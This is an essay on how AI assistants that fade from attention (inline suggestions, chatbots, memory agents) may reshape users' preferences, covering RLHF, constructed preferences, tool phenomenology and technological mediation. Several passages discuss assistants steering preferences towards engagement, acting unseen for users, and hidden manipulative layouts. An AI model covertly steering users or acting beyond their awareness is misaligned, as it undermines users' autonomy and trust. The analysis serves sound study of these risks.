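# How AI assistants that fade into everyday use change the goals users take to be their own

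## Preference-based alignment and the assumption that preferences stay fixed

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act according to what people want or value. Developers mostly use preference-based alignment, in which they ask people which of two answers is better, or record what people choose, and then train the system to produce more of what people favoured. This approach shaped the AI assistants now in everyday use. Here, "AI assistant" means a system built on a language model that suggests, advises, writes or acts for a user.

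People tend to stop noticing a tool once they use it well. A practised typist thinks about the letter rather than the keys. Unlike a keyboard, an AI assistant offers words, advice and plans. If users stop noticing the assistant too, it may change the preferences its developers trained it to serve, and users may take the changed preferences for their own.

### One user, three forms of assistant

Joan, an invented user, coordinates the volunteers at a town museum. When she answers an email, her mail program shows inline suggestions, a few words in grey ahead of the cursor, which she accepts by pressing a key. In the evening she opens a chatbot, describes her job, and asks what she should aim for in the coming year. She also has an agent with memory, which can read her mailbox and calendar, keeps notes on what she has told it, and acts when she isn't using it. In March it declines a meeting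 on her behalf because a note from January records that she wants her Fridays free.

The three differ in how much of their contribution Joan sees. Inline suggestions enter her own sentence a few words at a time. The chatbot's advice arrives as a separate text that she asked for and has to read. She does not see some of the agent's work unless she looks for it. A single product can take all three forms, but evidence about one form does not necessarily apply to the others.

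Joan's case also helps to separate attitudes, preferences, goals and values, which people often conflate in ordinary speech. An attitude is an evaluation of an issue or thing. Joan thinks well of the four-day week and would give it six out of seven on a survey. A preference is a ranking of one option over another. Offered four days at lower pay or five days at her present pay, Joan takes the five. A goal is an outcome that a person has adopted and means to bring about, such as opening a summer exhibition by June, which Joan has decided to do. Values are the lasting principles by which a person judges goals, preferences and actions. Fairness is one of Joan's values, and she judges her plans by whether they treat the volunteers fairly.

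None of these can simply be inferred from another. Joan likes the four-day week but turns it down because she has rent to pay. Psychologists call this mismatch the attitude-behaviour gap. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, explains that choices are poor evidence of values because circumstances may constrain people, or people may be trading one value against another or unsure. Preferences can also change while goals stay the same. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research showing that people often keep a goal while changing how they pursue it. If the chatbot talks Joan out of printed posters and into an online appeal for volunteers, her preference among means has changed but her goal of putting on the exhibition has not.

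Researchers use the word "preference" differently. Kanwal and Tran use it for everything from momentary wants to values. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, distinguish values from shallow preferences that operate only in specific instances. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that even in its narrow sense the word can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or a considered judgement in its favour. So an experiment which finds that an assistant changed people's answers on an attitude scale does not by itself show that their goals changed, let alone their values.

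### How comparisons become an assistant

The best-known method of preference-based alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps.

Developers start with a language model that can only continue text, then train it on examples of questions with good answers until it responds as an assistant would.

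Next they collect comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. The mark is relative: both answers may be poor, and one of them still wins. From many such marks the developers train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

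P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The model's prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. If two drafts of an email score the same, the model predicts an even split. If one draft scores a point higher, the model predicts that 73% of judgements will favour it, and a two-point gap raises this to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to raise the probability it gives to the choices people made.

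In the last step, the assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model stands in for the people who made the comparisons.

Preference-based training leaves out much about people's preferences. Some interfaces let people rate how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of up to eight points, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce this rating to a win or loss before training. The data also omits people's reasons. The standard reward function takes the prompt and the answer as inputs, but not who is judging or when.

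The judges are often paid annotators, but they can also be users like Joan, since many applications show two answers side by side or put a thumbs-up button under each reply. Depending on the application, the company may train on these signals or only use them to evaluate its models.

Developers no longer train models with RLHF alone. They also write down how a model should behave and generate training data from that document. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model judges which of two answers better follows a written principle, in place of a person. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, the company's own such document, as its formal framework for model behaviour. On tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, developers reward correctness directly.

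Human feedback remains central to current training in general, according to Sharma and colleagues, two of whom list Anthropic as their affiliation. Lambert reports that companies still treat human data as a major technical advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons are noisy with little bias, while synthetic ones have little noise and more bias. Written specifications weaken the link between an assistant and any one user's clicks but don't remove it, because people's judgements still help decide which behaviour counts as helpful.

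### The assumption, and preferences that form on the spot

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) write in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that alignment techniques model human preferences with a single, static reward function. This assumes that the preferences exist before anyone measures them or uses the assistant, and that using the assistant doesn't change them.

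Hardly anyone would defend either assumption as a fact about people. Both simplify modelling, and they are often harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat preferences as static when a system deals with a user over a short time and the wider social setting matters little. Joan's taste in closing lines probably won't change over one email, but the assumption is harder to justify for an agent that works with her for a year. For assistants of that scope, they propose alignment with the norms of a good assistant instead. Carroll and colleagues keep the reward function but let it change as the assistant acts.

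Research on judgement has challenged the idea that preferences exist before measurement for decades. It has found that people often construct a preference when asked for it, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard illustration, in which people choose differently when they read of a "90% survival rate" than when they read of a "10% mortality rate", though the two phrases carry the same information. The wording helps to form a ranking of treatments that was unfinished before they read the question.

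Ghafouri and colleagues then looked for the same thing in the kind of data used to train assistants, using two public datasets in which an annotator had sometimes rated the same or nearly the same material more than once. One annotator scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. Another scored a neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, presumably because neutrality can look balanced or evasive depending on what the annotator has in mind. The Kanye case looks like a constructed preference, but the annotator who rated the greetings probably had no preference about them, and the researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

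The paper's clearest evidence of how common this is comes from three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing in different words. Annotators rated how harmful each prompt was, and most judgements changed little with the wording. The same person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. Three pairs is a small sample, and careless annotators could account for some of the differences, though Ghafouri and colleagues say that the inconsistency persists among people who passed attention checks.

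Errors of this sort did not cancel out here, though a defender of current practice could argue that they do over thousands of annotators. The less consistent annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent ones, and removing the high-inconsistency annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. It is still unknown whether an assistant trained on the filtered data would behave any better.

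Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people build preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are not arbitrary. These reasons and values may be steadier than the rankings people build from them. The fact that people construct preferences during a survey makes it more plausible that an assistant could change them, but doesn't show that one does. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that making a choice can itself alter later preferences, most often when the earlier ones were weak or uncertain, as Joan's plans for next year are in the week she first thinks about them.

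### Four claims that can fail separately

According to the argument about unnoticed assistants, the user stops noticing the assistant, using it shifts the user's preferences, and the user does not notice the shift. Developers then train the assistant to satisfy the shifted preferences, or the assistant goes on to serve that user according to them. Any of these steps can fail to happen while the others still do, though people tend to present them as a single process. If a user is fully aware of every suggestion and her preferences shift anyway, the problem for alignment remains but the remedy is different. If her preferences shift but nothing about the shift ever reaches a training set or a stored memory, the effect is limited to her.

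To say that an assistant fades from attention is to claim that it becomes transparent in use, meaning that a skilled user attends to the task and no longer notices the tool. (In writing about AI, "transparent" more often means that a tool's workings are open to inspection.) Supporting this claim takes evidence, gathered during use, about where people look, what they can recall of the suggestions they accepted, and whether practised users notice less than beginners do. The evidence would have to cover each form of assistant, since a chatbot that a user opens on purpose may never fade the way grey autocomplete text does.

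An assistant's influence on a person's preferences is the difference between how those preferences develop with the assistant and how they would have developed without it. Nobody can observe both for the same person, so researchers need to randomly assign people to groups with and without the assistant, then measure their preferences in a setting where the assistant is absent. Both groups should answer the same questions beforehand, because the questions may create preferences. A follow-up weeks later would show whether any change lasts. Even then, a shift may just be learning, if the assistant told people something true that they had not known.

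Users can notice an assistant without noticing its effect on them. Joan might remember every grey phrase she accepted and sincerely deny that any of them changed her mind. A study would therefore have to ask people whether the assistant influenced them and compare their answers with the shift it measured in their group. Some users do notice, but late. In an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues found people who had sent messages drafted by the assistant and regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Researchers can find such cases in conversations, but they can't tell from them how many people never had second thoughts.

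Showing that shifted preferences become the training target requires ratings given after long use, a training run that included them, and evidence that the assistant's behaviour changed as a result. Outsiders can rarely trace these steps because, according to Lambert, the collection of preference data is among the most opaque parts of the process. Sharma and colleagues provide partial evidence from thumbs-up ratings. They flagged conversations that risked leaving users with distorted beliefs, value judgements that were not really their own, or actions at odds with their values. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risk at above-baseline rates. Training on such approval could reinforce the assistant's behaviour in these conversations, but the finding does not establish that the users' preferences had shifted or that anyone trained on their ratings.

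An agent with memory can pick up a user's changed preferences much more directly, without retraining. If Joan comes to share the agent's idea of a good year and tells it so, the agent saves a note and plans from it the next day.

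## How a tool drops out of its user's attention

The idea that people stop noticing good tools comes from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that describes experience from the point of view of the person having it. Martin Heidegger gave the best-known example in *Being and Time* (1927). A skilled carpenter driving nails thinks about the table she is making and is not aware of the hammer as an object with a certain weight and shape. Heidegger called a tool used this way "ready-to-hand".

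The carpenter notices the hammer again when something goes wrong. If its head works loose and it can't do its job, the hammer becomes what Heidegger called "unready-to-hand". If she puts it down and studies it as an object with a certain weight and size, it is "present-at-hand".

In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), Maurice Merleau-Ponty gives the example of a blind person's cane. A beginner feels pressure in the palm and works out that there must be a kerb, while an experienced user feels the kerb at the cane's tip. The experienced user no longer notices the cane, though everything they know about the kerb comes through it. This makes the cane more like an AI assistant than the hammer is.

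*The reappearing tool* (Wheeler, 2018) describes a modern counterpart to the blind person's cane, a camera that turns images into vibrations on the user's skin. With practice, users stop feeling the vibrations and perceive objects in the room. Some can turn their attention back to their skin with effort, but then they stop perceiving the objects.

None of these users has to understand how the tool works. A tool can be transparent in use or open to inspection without being both. Joan's mail program could drop out of her attention even if nobody, including its developers, could explain why it proposed "at your earliest convenience" over "when you can". Anyone can see how a bicycle chain works, but when it keeps slipping, the rider can think of little else. So publishing an assistant's workings would not by itself make users notice it.

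### A mouse that misbehaves

For decades, the main support for Heidegger's description was that readers found it true to their own experience. *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand* (Dotov, Nie and Chemero, 2010) tested it with a computer mouse. Students used the mouse to herd a dot that moved away from the pointer, trying to keep it in a small grey circle for a minute while counting backwards aloud in threes. About halfway through, the pointer jumped around its correct position for three seconds in one experiment and six in another, and then the mouse worked normally again. The researchers adjusted the fault so that most people could keep playing.

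They reasoned that attention is limited, so counting should suffer when the mouse misbehaves and the player has to attend to it as well as to the dot and the numbers. The counting rate did drop sharply during the fault, then recovered. A later paper, *Readiness-to-hand, extended cognition, and multifractality* (Nie, Dotov and Chemero, 2011), put the rate during the fault at close to zero. The result comes from nine of the thirteen participants. The researchers excluded two who lost control of the dot and two who stopped counting and forgot to start again, though those last two arguably fit the prediction best.

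The other experiment recorded the hand movements of six students, to see whether hand and mouse worked as a single system. The analysis measures how the typical size of fluctuations, F, grows with the length of the time window, n:

F(n) ∝ n^α

An α near 1 means that the fluctuations stay related to one another over long stretches, which the researchers took as a sign of a smoothly integrated system, while an α of 0.5 means that they have no lasting relation. During the fault, α fell towards 0.5 but stayed just above it.

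The counting result is more relevant to attention, though Dotov and colleagues acknowledge that they tracked attention only indirectly. The counting might also have stopped if the dot had suddenly sped up while the mouse worked normally, but the experiment did not test this.

The movement result is harder to interpret. Nie and colleagues reanalysed it because a system of separate parts can also produce an α near 1. Their richer measure, the spread of a range of exponents, narrowed from 0.236 to 0.202 during the fault, as they expected, but stayed narrow, at 0.199, after the mouse recovered, which they had not predicted. In *Bee-ing In the World*, Sanches de Oliveira, Riehm and Annand had ten students follow a virtual bee with their gaze, and found that a closely related exponent shifted when they removed visual or spatial information, although no tool had broken. They suggest that the students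 with the faulty mouse were moving it to find out what was wrong. In a 2017 follow-up, *Cognitive and movement measures reflect the transition to presence-at-hand*, Dotov, Nie and colleagues did again find looser integration of hand and mouse, under a stronger disturbance.

These experiments make it plausible that users notice a tool when it malfunctions. They are less reassuring about assistants, because an assistant can influence someone without malfunctioning. Joan would notice a garbled suggestion, but nothing would alert her to a fluent one that makes her email slightly firmer than she intended.

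### Four relations between people and technology

Unlike a mouse, which only passes on its user's movements, an AI assistant contributes content, and where that content reaches the user affects whether she notices it. In *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990), the philosopher Don Ihde distinguished four relations between people and technology. Peter-Paul Verbeek later developed these into an account of how tools shape their users.

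In an embodiment relation, a person perceives or acts through the technology, as with spectacles or the cane. Ihde wrote this as (I–technology) → world, where the brackets group the technology with the person. In a hermeneutic relation, I → (technology–world), the person reads the technology to learn about the world. Someone indoors can look at a thermometer and know it is cold out without feeling cold. In an alterity relation, I → technology (–world), the person interacts with the technology as something like another party, as when playing a game against a computer. In a background relation, the technology forms part of the surroundings and runs without anyone attending to it, as central heating does.

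Inline suggestions come closest to embodiment. Joan is thinking about the volunteer she is writing to, and the grey words appear inside her own line. But she also has to read them, so the relation is partly hermeneutic. Andrada's *Transparency and the Phenomenology of Extended Cognition* uses Richard Heersmink's distinction between procedural transparency, which means operating a tool without thinking about how, and informational transparency, which means understanding what it presents without effort. Joan might learn to press the key without thinking within a week, and she can understand a short English phrase without effort from the start. We can't infer from either whether she still judges the phrase before accepting it.

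Joan mostly stands in an alterity relation to the chatbot. She addresses it, and the reply comes back as somebody else's text. Wheeler likewise expects devices that people talk to, such as Siri and Alexa, to stay more noticeable than information projected into a wearer's field of view. Of the three assistants, the chatbot is the most likely to keep seeming like another party. Even so, if Joan asks it to summarise a long funding report, she reads the report through the summary, and may soon be thinking about the funding rather than what the chatbot left out.

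The user's relation to the agent changes with the task: it is another party when she gives it instructions and part of the background when it declines a meeting for her. She doesn't notice this background work, but that isn't strictly transparency in use, because she never learned to handle it and isn't using it at that moment. The list of urgent emails that the agent shows her each morning is a better candidate for fading. After a few months of working from that list, she may stop thinking of it as mail that the agent ranked as urgent and see it simply as her urgent mail.

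### Whether an assistant's classifications can become the user's own

Wheeler's argument is about a device much like this one, a "cognitive assistant" that James Kozloski of IBM had patented. It would monitor its owner, learn the patterns of her life, predict what she needed to know, and tell her or prompt her to remember it. It would therefore be classifying what kind of situation she was in.

Machine-learning systems sometimes classify things differently from people. Wheeler's example is an image classifier that had learned to recognise cars but labelled pictures of cars "not cars" after researchers made changes too slight for the eye to detect. If a cognitive assistant became transparent in use, its owner could act on such odd classifications without noticing. Wheeler then considers, without defending, the view that a device must be transparent in use to be part of its user's mind. On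 this view, if a transparent assistant also meets the other conditions, its classifications belong to its owner. They have the same standing as her unconscious beliefs, including when other people judge her morally for what she does.

Suppose Joan's agent marks volunteers as dependable or undependable based on how fast they answer email. Joan knows that one of the slowest has never missed a shift. But she draws up the rota from the agent's list, and by autumn the slow repliers are getting fewer shifts. On Wheeler's reasoning, she may now count as believing that the slow repliers are undependable.

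The argument holds only if the assistant is transparent in use and is part of Joan's thinking, and both conditions are open to doubt.

Wheeler, in *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, argues that a smart device might drop out of its user's attention the way a hammer does, even though it categorises and draws inferences. The brain does both all the time without our noticing, and a hammer goes unnoticed in use despite being outside the body. Wheeler claims only that such fading is possible. Andrada gives a reason to expect less of it than the hammer example suggests, which is that experts often attend to what they are doing. One classical guitarist, for example, thinks about his movements while performing, and plays well. Such attention need not feel like effort, so an assistant that feels effortless to use may still have its user's attention.

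The second premise depends on the extended mind, an idea that Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. They imagined Otto, who has mild Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, while another visitor, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did, and that the notebook was part of his mind. Opponents answer that the notebook only helps a mind that is entirely inside his head.

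Some supporters of the extended mind say that Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind only because he uses it as automatically as Inga uses her memory. Smart, Andrada and Clowes reject that condition in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*. They point out that we can tell a piston is part of an engine without asking about anyone's experience, so whether something is a part can't generally depend on experience. If Otto were fully aware of his notebook but behaved exactly as before, we would have no reason to credit him with different beliefs. And if a pen breaks during a long multiplication, the person notices the pen because the calculation has stopped, so noticing it isn't what took it out of the process.

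In their view, people associate transparency with the extended mind because of how we credit people with abilities. We say that a fluent user of pen and paper "can do long multiplication" and overlook the skill with those tools that it takes. When someone struggles to use a tool, we notice the struggle and withhold the credit. Transparency tends to accompany fluent use, but the credit depends on what the person can reliably do.

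In *Phenomenal transparency and the boundary of cognition*, Naeem defends the condition by restating it: the user must be able to use the tool without having to attend to its properties, but she may still notice it. For example, a practised user of the camera-and-vibration device can stand in front of a mirror and use the device to perceive it on her own forehead. She is then attending to the device while using it transparently. Occasional fumbling need not disqualify her either, if having an extended belief depends on how someone tends to use a tool.

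The two sides would treat Joan's list differently. By Naeem's standard, she could look straight at the list, know that the agent made it, and still use it transparently, as long as she drew up the rota from it without thinking about how the agent produced it. A label reading "sorted by your assistant" might change nothing. Smart and colleagues would judge by Joan's behaviour. If a colleague asked her about the slow replier who never misses a shift, and she immediately said he was dependable, it would be hard to argue that she believed the list. They make the same point about Otto, arguing that if he doubted his notebook and went somewhere else, we would have little reason to credit him with the belief written in it.

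Dotov and colleagues also took their mouse results as support for the extended mind, and Favela, Amon and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Evidence for Extended Cognitive Systems*, call the mouse study a rare direct test of the idea. But measuring how smoothly a hand and a mouse move together can't establish whether Joan believes what is written on a list.

Neither side, nor Wheeler, thinks that fading is enough to make an assistant's classifications the user's own. The user would at least also have to rely on them without checking. The practical worry remains even if the extended mind theory is wrong, since the slow repliers lose their shifts whether the error is in Joan's mind or only in her software. Wheeler's remedy is to design smart devices that stay noticeable without getting in the way.

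### Fading by degrees

A user can be partly aware of a tool, though Heidegger's categories can suggest that it is either invisible or in the way. Wheeler describes cases in between, from a driver who adjusts almost without effort to a slightly weak clutch to a mechanic who has to reason out a recurring engine fault. How far a tool fades also varies between users. Andrada cites research on teenagers who speak through speech-generating devices, which are 15 to 25 times slower than natural speech. Such a user may be highly skilled and still never stop noticing the device, because it can't keep up with conversation. A study of assistants would therefore do better to ask how far an assistant has faded, for whom, and in which part of the work.

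Researchers could adapt the mouse experiment to inline suggestions. People would write emails while pressing a pedal whenever they heard a tone, and for a few seconds the program would delay or scramble its suggestions. If practised users have stopped attending to the suggestions, they should respond to the tone quickly before the disruption and slowly during it, while beginners should be slow throughout. The study would also need a period when the email itself became harder to write, to distinguish the effect of attending to the tool from that of a harder task.

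An eye tracker can show that Joan looked at a suggestion, but not that she noticed it was one. To test that, researchers could show her sentences from her emails minutes after she wrote them and ask which words the program had supplied. Mistakes alone would prove little, because people also forget what they typed. If she mistook more of the program's words for her own over time, without also mistaking more of her own for the program's, that would be better evidence that she had stopped noticing the suggestions.

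Another test is to plant suggestions that are fluent but wrong, such as one that gives the volunteers the wrong day, and count how many users accept. This measures whether users check the suggestions, which matters on either account of the extended mind. It also doesn't rely on people's reports of their own attention, which can be misleading. In a supermarket study that Wheeler describes, a small display on the trolley rated products as people shopped. Shoppers said it didn't disturb them, but it slowed them down, and they looked up more alternatives when a rating was neutral or negative, so they were evidently paying it some attention.

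Researchers could test whether the agent has faded from Joan's attention by asking her on a Friday what it had done for her that week and comparing her answer with its log. They would have to ask in both her first week with the agent and her fortieth. If she misses just as much in the first week, the agent hasn't faded, because she never saw that work.

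## How a tool in use shapes what its user wants

A tool still affects what its user sees and does after she stops noticing it. Peter-Paul Verbeek uses the term "mediation" for the way a tool in use shapes how the world appears to its user and how she acts and judges. In *Materializing Morality* (2006), he treats perception and action separately.

A tool amplifies some aspects of the world its user perceives and reduces others. Someone who looks at a tree through an infrared camera loses most of what the naked eye would see, but can tell whether the tree is healthy. A tool also "invites" some actions and "inhibits" others. Drivers slow down for a speed bump because it could damage the car, and people throw plastic cups away because the cups don't survive repeated washing.

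A tool can also change its user's behaviour in ways she never intended. In one of Verbeek's examples, a person who wants to prepare meals quickly buys a microwave oven and ends up regularly eating instant meals alone. Her preferences may not have changed, since she might still rather eat with her family. But choices can alter later preferences, as Kanwal and Tran noted, and after some years she may prefer to eat alone.

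Mediation can work even when users notice the tool, as when drivers slow down for a speed bump they can see. When a tool fades from attention, its user has fewer chances to object to how it affects her.

### The ultrasound scan

Verbeek's best-known case is the ultrasound scan that doctors offer during pregnancy. *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality* (Verbeek, 2008) describes the two routine scans then available to couples in the Netherlands. The first, at 10 to 12 weeks, dated the pregnancy and estimated the risk of Down's syndrome from the thickness of the fetus's nape. The second, at 20 weeks, looked for defects ranging from heart conditions to a cleft lip, at a stage when abortion was still legal under certain conditions.

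An ultrasound image shows the fetus apart from the mother's body, and a fetus less than ten centimetres long can look as big as a newborn. Parents may learn its sex, start using a name, and put the print in the baby album. This makes it easier to think of the fetus as a person. The scan also produces measurements and risk estimates, which make the fetus a patient as well.

Suppose a couple goes to the early scan just to learn the due date. They know that the practitioner can see the fetus's neck, and may find themselves trying to read her face. If she tells them the risk of Down's syndrome is raised, they can find out for certain only through amniocentesis, which, by Verbeek's figures, caused a miscarriage in about 1 in 250 cases. For many couples, that risk was higher than the chance that the child had the syndrome. If the test finds it, they have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy.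 Couples who refuse the scan are also making a decision, and where most people accept it, others may think them irresponsible.

Verbeek argues that the scan can encourage abortion by making a defect seem like preventable suffering, or discourage it by strengthening the parents' bond with the fetus. His most direct evidence about outcomes is a 2006 newspaper report that the 20-week scan appeared to increase abortions for less severe defects such as a harelip. Even if the report is right, some of these parents may always have preferred to end such a pregnancy, and the scan only revealed the defect. His argument is more convincing about how the preference arises, because few couples would have had a view on ending a pregnancy over a harelip before a scan could show one.

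He thinks parents still have some freedom. Drawing on Michel Foucault, he describes freedom as how people deal with the influences on them, since nobody can escape influence altogether. A couple can use the scan only to learn the due date, accept a risk estimate so that they can prepare, have every test, or refuse them all. But they can choose deliberately among these options only if they know beforehand what the scan may lead to.

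### Values that keep their name and change their meaning

The parents in Verbeek's example make new decisions, but he says less about whether the values behind those decisions change. Kudina argues in *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology* (2023) that values can change, because people reinterpret them as they work out how to live with a technology. In an example she borrows from the philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra, a considerate host in the 1950s offered guests a cigarette. A host who did so today might seem inconsiderate, though the cigarette is much the same and the host still cares about being considerate.

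Kudina studied Google Glass, glasses with a camera and a small screen that Google introduced in 2013. Google treated privacy as control over information, so it stressed that wearers decided who saw their recordings. Kudina went through 2,064 comments under a satirical YouTube video about how not to be rude while wearing Glass and closely analysed 96 of them.

The commenters were concerned about more than data. Some worried that a date might be reading messages or filming them while they talked. One did not want a wearer walking into the sauna at the gym. Others wanted people to enjoy an experience without posting it online, or expected strangers in the street to leave them alone.

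These comments show that people mean several things by privacy, and that Glass prompted them to express those meanings. Kudina had no earlier comments from the same people for comparison, so the comments don't show whether anyone's idea of privacy changed. Most of the commenters were also imagining Glass rather than using it. She calls the study exploratory.

If she is right, though, surveys could easily miss this kind of change. Joan values fairness and has always thought a fair rota makes allowances for the volunteer with a long bus ride and the one with a sick father. Then her agent starts showing her a bar chart of shifts per person. A year later, she calls a rota fair when the bars are level. If she were asked in a survey how much fairness matters to her, she would give the same answer as before.

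### A suggested reply

Ray, who has worked every Saturday at the museum for six years, emails Joan to say he can't do Saturdays any more. Under his message, her mail program offers three replies: "No problem, thanks for letting me know!", "Can you do Sundays instead?" and "Could you find someone to cover?"

All three replies amplify one aspect of Ray's message, the gap in the rota, and reduce another, that a man who never misses a Saturday has stopped coming and hasn't said why. The wording also matters, since "No problem" commits Joan to a view she may not hold. The order matters too if she tends to tap whatever comes first. And tapping any of them takes less effort than typing.

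The program offers Joan three replies, none of which involves ringing Ray to ask whether he is all right. She may ignore all three and type "Would Thursdays suit you?", but that still answers the question about the rota. The suggestions may have determined what her email was about, even though the program would record that she rejected them.

If a colleague had asked, Joan would have said she'd rather ring him. Her preference hasn't changed, because she never thought of phoning and so never compared it with anything. But if she taps the second reply, the program records only that she chose it over two others. Her choice depends partly on which replies the menu offered, so it gives a developer only partial evidence of what she wants.

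Joan's preference could change later, through habit. Daniel Susser, in *Transparent Media and the Development of Digital Habits*, writes that people form good habits through feedback, as when a driver turns the wheel too far and feels the car lurch. Digital media hide many of the effects of people's actions, so people form habits in response only to the effects they can see. Joan sees her inbox get shorter, but she doesn't see Ray reading "No problem" after six years of Saturdays. After enough of these exchanges, she may come to prefer settling such things by email.

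An assistant can also create responsibilities, as the scan does. Suppose Joan's agent labels three volunteers "at risk of leaving". She now has to decide whether to act, and if one of them leaves, she'll have had a warning.

### When the assistant acts first

Unlike the microwave and the speed bump, which do nothing until someone uses them, an assistant can predict what its user is about to do and do it for her. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, argue that generative AI "intercepts" people's initiatives in this way. They believe preferences form and change through a person's dealings with other people and things, rather than being a fixed set that an assistant could look up. On their view, an assistant that takes over some of those dealings takes part in forming its user's preferences.

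Schiller and colleagues give the everyday example of a phone assistant that alerts its user when it's time to leave for her next meeting. She no longer has to check the calendar, search her email for the address or open a map. They accept that this could spare her many distractions, but it also removes moments when she might have looked at the calendar and realised that she didn't want to go.

They describe two ways this could develop. The assistant might keep feeding its user's existing preferences back to her, making it harder for her to realise she wants something different. Or it might steer her preferences towards whatever keeps her using it. Commercial products could do both.

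Joan's agent could keep acting on its January note that she likes to stay at home on Fridays. Suppose the curators start a Friday meeting in September that she would enjoy, and the agent declines the invitation before she sees it. She doesn't complain, so the agent's prediction looks correct, just as it would if she really had wanted to stay at home.

*The Intercepted Self* is a philosophical argument and presents no data. The opposite could also happen, since saving an hour on email might give Joan more time to think about what she wants from the year.

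### Hidden influence, intended or not

Susser's *Invisible Influence* gives a reason to worry about who controls this influence. He starts from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's finding that people's decisions depend partly on how the options are laid out, which they called the "choice architecture". Cafeteria diners, for instance, are more likely to take food at eye level.

Susser then imagines a cafeteria that rearranges itself for every person who walks in. Websites and apps can already do this, using information about each user's interests and weaknesses. Because practised users stop noticing the technology, they rarely notice the arrangement. Susser defines manipulation as imposing a hidden influence on someone's decision-making, so whoever controls a personalised layout that users don't notice can manipulate them. People under such influence act for reasons they don't understand and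 therefore can't endorse, and they may act against their own interests.

One of his examples is the fitness app Garmin Connect. When a user had walked less than usual, it showed a list of ten healthy work habits, one of them an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. Another is the ride-hailing company Uber, which used to show its drivers a coloured map of demand with the exact extra pay in each area. In October 2015, it removed the figures but kept the colours. Drivers who had learned to head for the red areas could keep doing so without knowing what they would earn.

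The Uber case suggests that fading matters less than Susser implies, because drivers who were looking straight at the map could still miss that red areas no longer came with a stated price. His argument also shows only that companies are in a position to manipulate people, not how often they succeed.

Much mediation is unintended. Architects installed revolving doors to keep out draughts, but the doors also excluded people in wheelchairs. The same technology can mediate by accident in one place and on purpose in another. Dutch clinics offered ultrasound to date pregnancies and find defects, but the offer unintentionally made refusing a scan a decision. Some laws elsewhere openly use ultrasound to influence women by requiring them to have a scan and see the images before an abortion. According to *Seeing, Feeling, Doing*, an article on these laws, they are based on the presumption that seeing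 the fetus changes how a woman may act towards it.

In practice, an influence can be counted as intended if someone built or kept a feature partly because of its effect on people's choices. Garmin's advertisement meets this test because it was there to sell something. The three replies to Ray probably don't, since a developer would only have wanted short answers that people use, not to stop Joan phoning him. But if the company finds that the replies lead people to phone each other less, and keeps them because those people spend longer in the app, the influence becomes intended even though nothing on Joan's screen has changed.

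Joan's preferences may shift just as far in either case. The difference matters for blame and remedies, since a rule against manipulation would cover the fitness app but not the revolving door. Verbeek holds designers responsible for both kinds of influence. He argues that tools will shape what people do anyway, so designers should try to anticipate how.

### Objections to the theory

Every tool amplifies some things and reduces others, so showing that AI assistants do this adds little. Ritter (2024), in *Technological Mediation without Empirical Borders*, makes a related criticism of postphenomenology, the school of Ihde, Verbeek and Kudina. Its members study one technology at a time but have no stated way of choosing which. The newest technology may not be the most influential, and nobody can identify the most influential one before studying it. A defender could answer that the theory supplies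 questions whose answers differ from tool to tool. For example, an AI assistant can propose a writer's next sentence, unlike a pencil. This makes the theory a good source of hypotheses, but they still need testing.

The theory also doesn't predict how large an effect will be. Verbeek's scan can make abortion more likely or less, and Kudina says her approach offers no "generalizing predictions" about the impact of Glass. Verbeek would reply that effects depend on how people take up a tool. He notes that the typewriter began as equipment to help blind people write. That's a fair reason not to expect one number for all assistants, but studies could still measure average effects, as trials do for medicines that affect people differently.

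Ritter mainly complains that the concepts are unclear. Postphenomenologists don't define technology, and they reduce mediation to relations between people and devices, usually one person and one device. In their diagrams, the arrows run only from the person towards the world. They also concentrate on tools in use, though air travel has made the world smaller even for people who never fly.

Both omissions matter for assistants. Joan's agent sorts her mail and writes notes about her while she sleeps. If her volunteers all start using assistants to write warm, well-organised emails, her own may look curt to her, and she may want an assistant for that reason alone.

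The school has partial answers. Its members avoid a general definition because they don't want to treat technology as a single force that dominates people. Ritter, who wants to repair the theory rather than abandon it, acknowledges that Verbeek and Bas de Boer have since tried to describe influence in both directions. Kudina reports the charge that the field is "not empirical enough" and responds by studying what people say about a technology.

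### Telling mediation from persuasion

An assistant can also change someone's mind by ordinary persuasion, when she reads a reason and finds it convincing. Verbeek contrasts a traffic sign, which slows drivers because of what it means, with a speed bump, which slows them because of what it would do to the car. Joan's suggested replies work both ways, since she reads them and can click them to save typing. Separating the two effects would take experiments.

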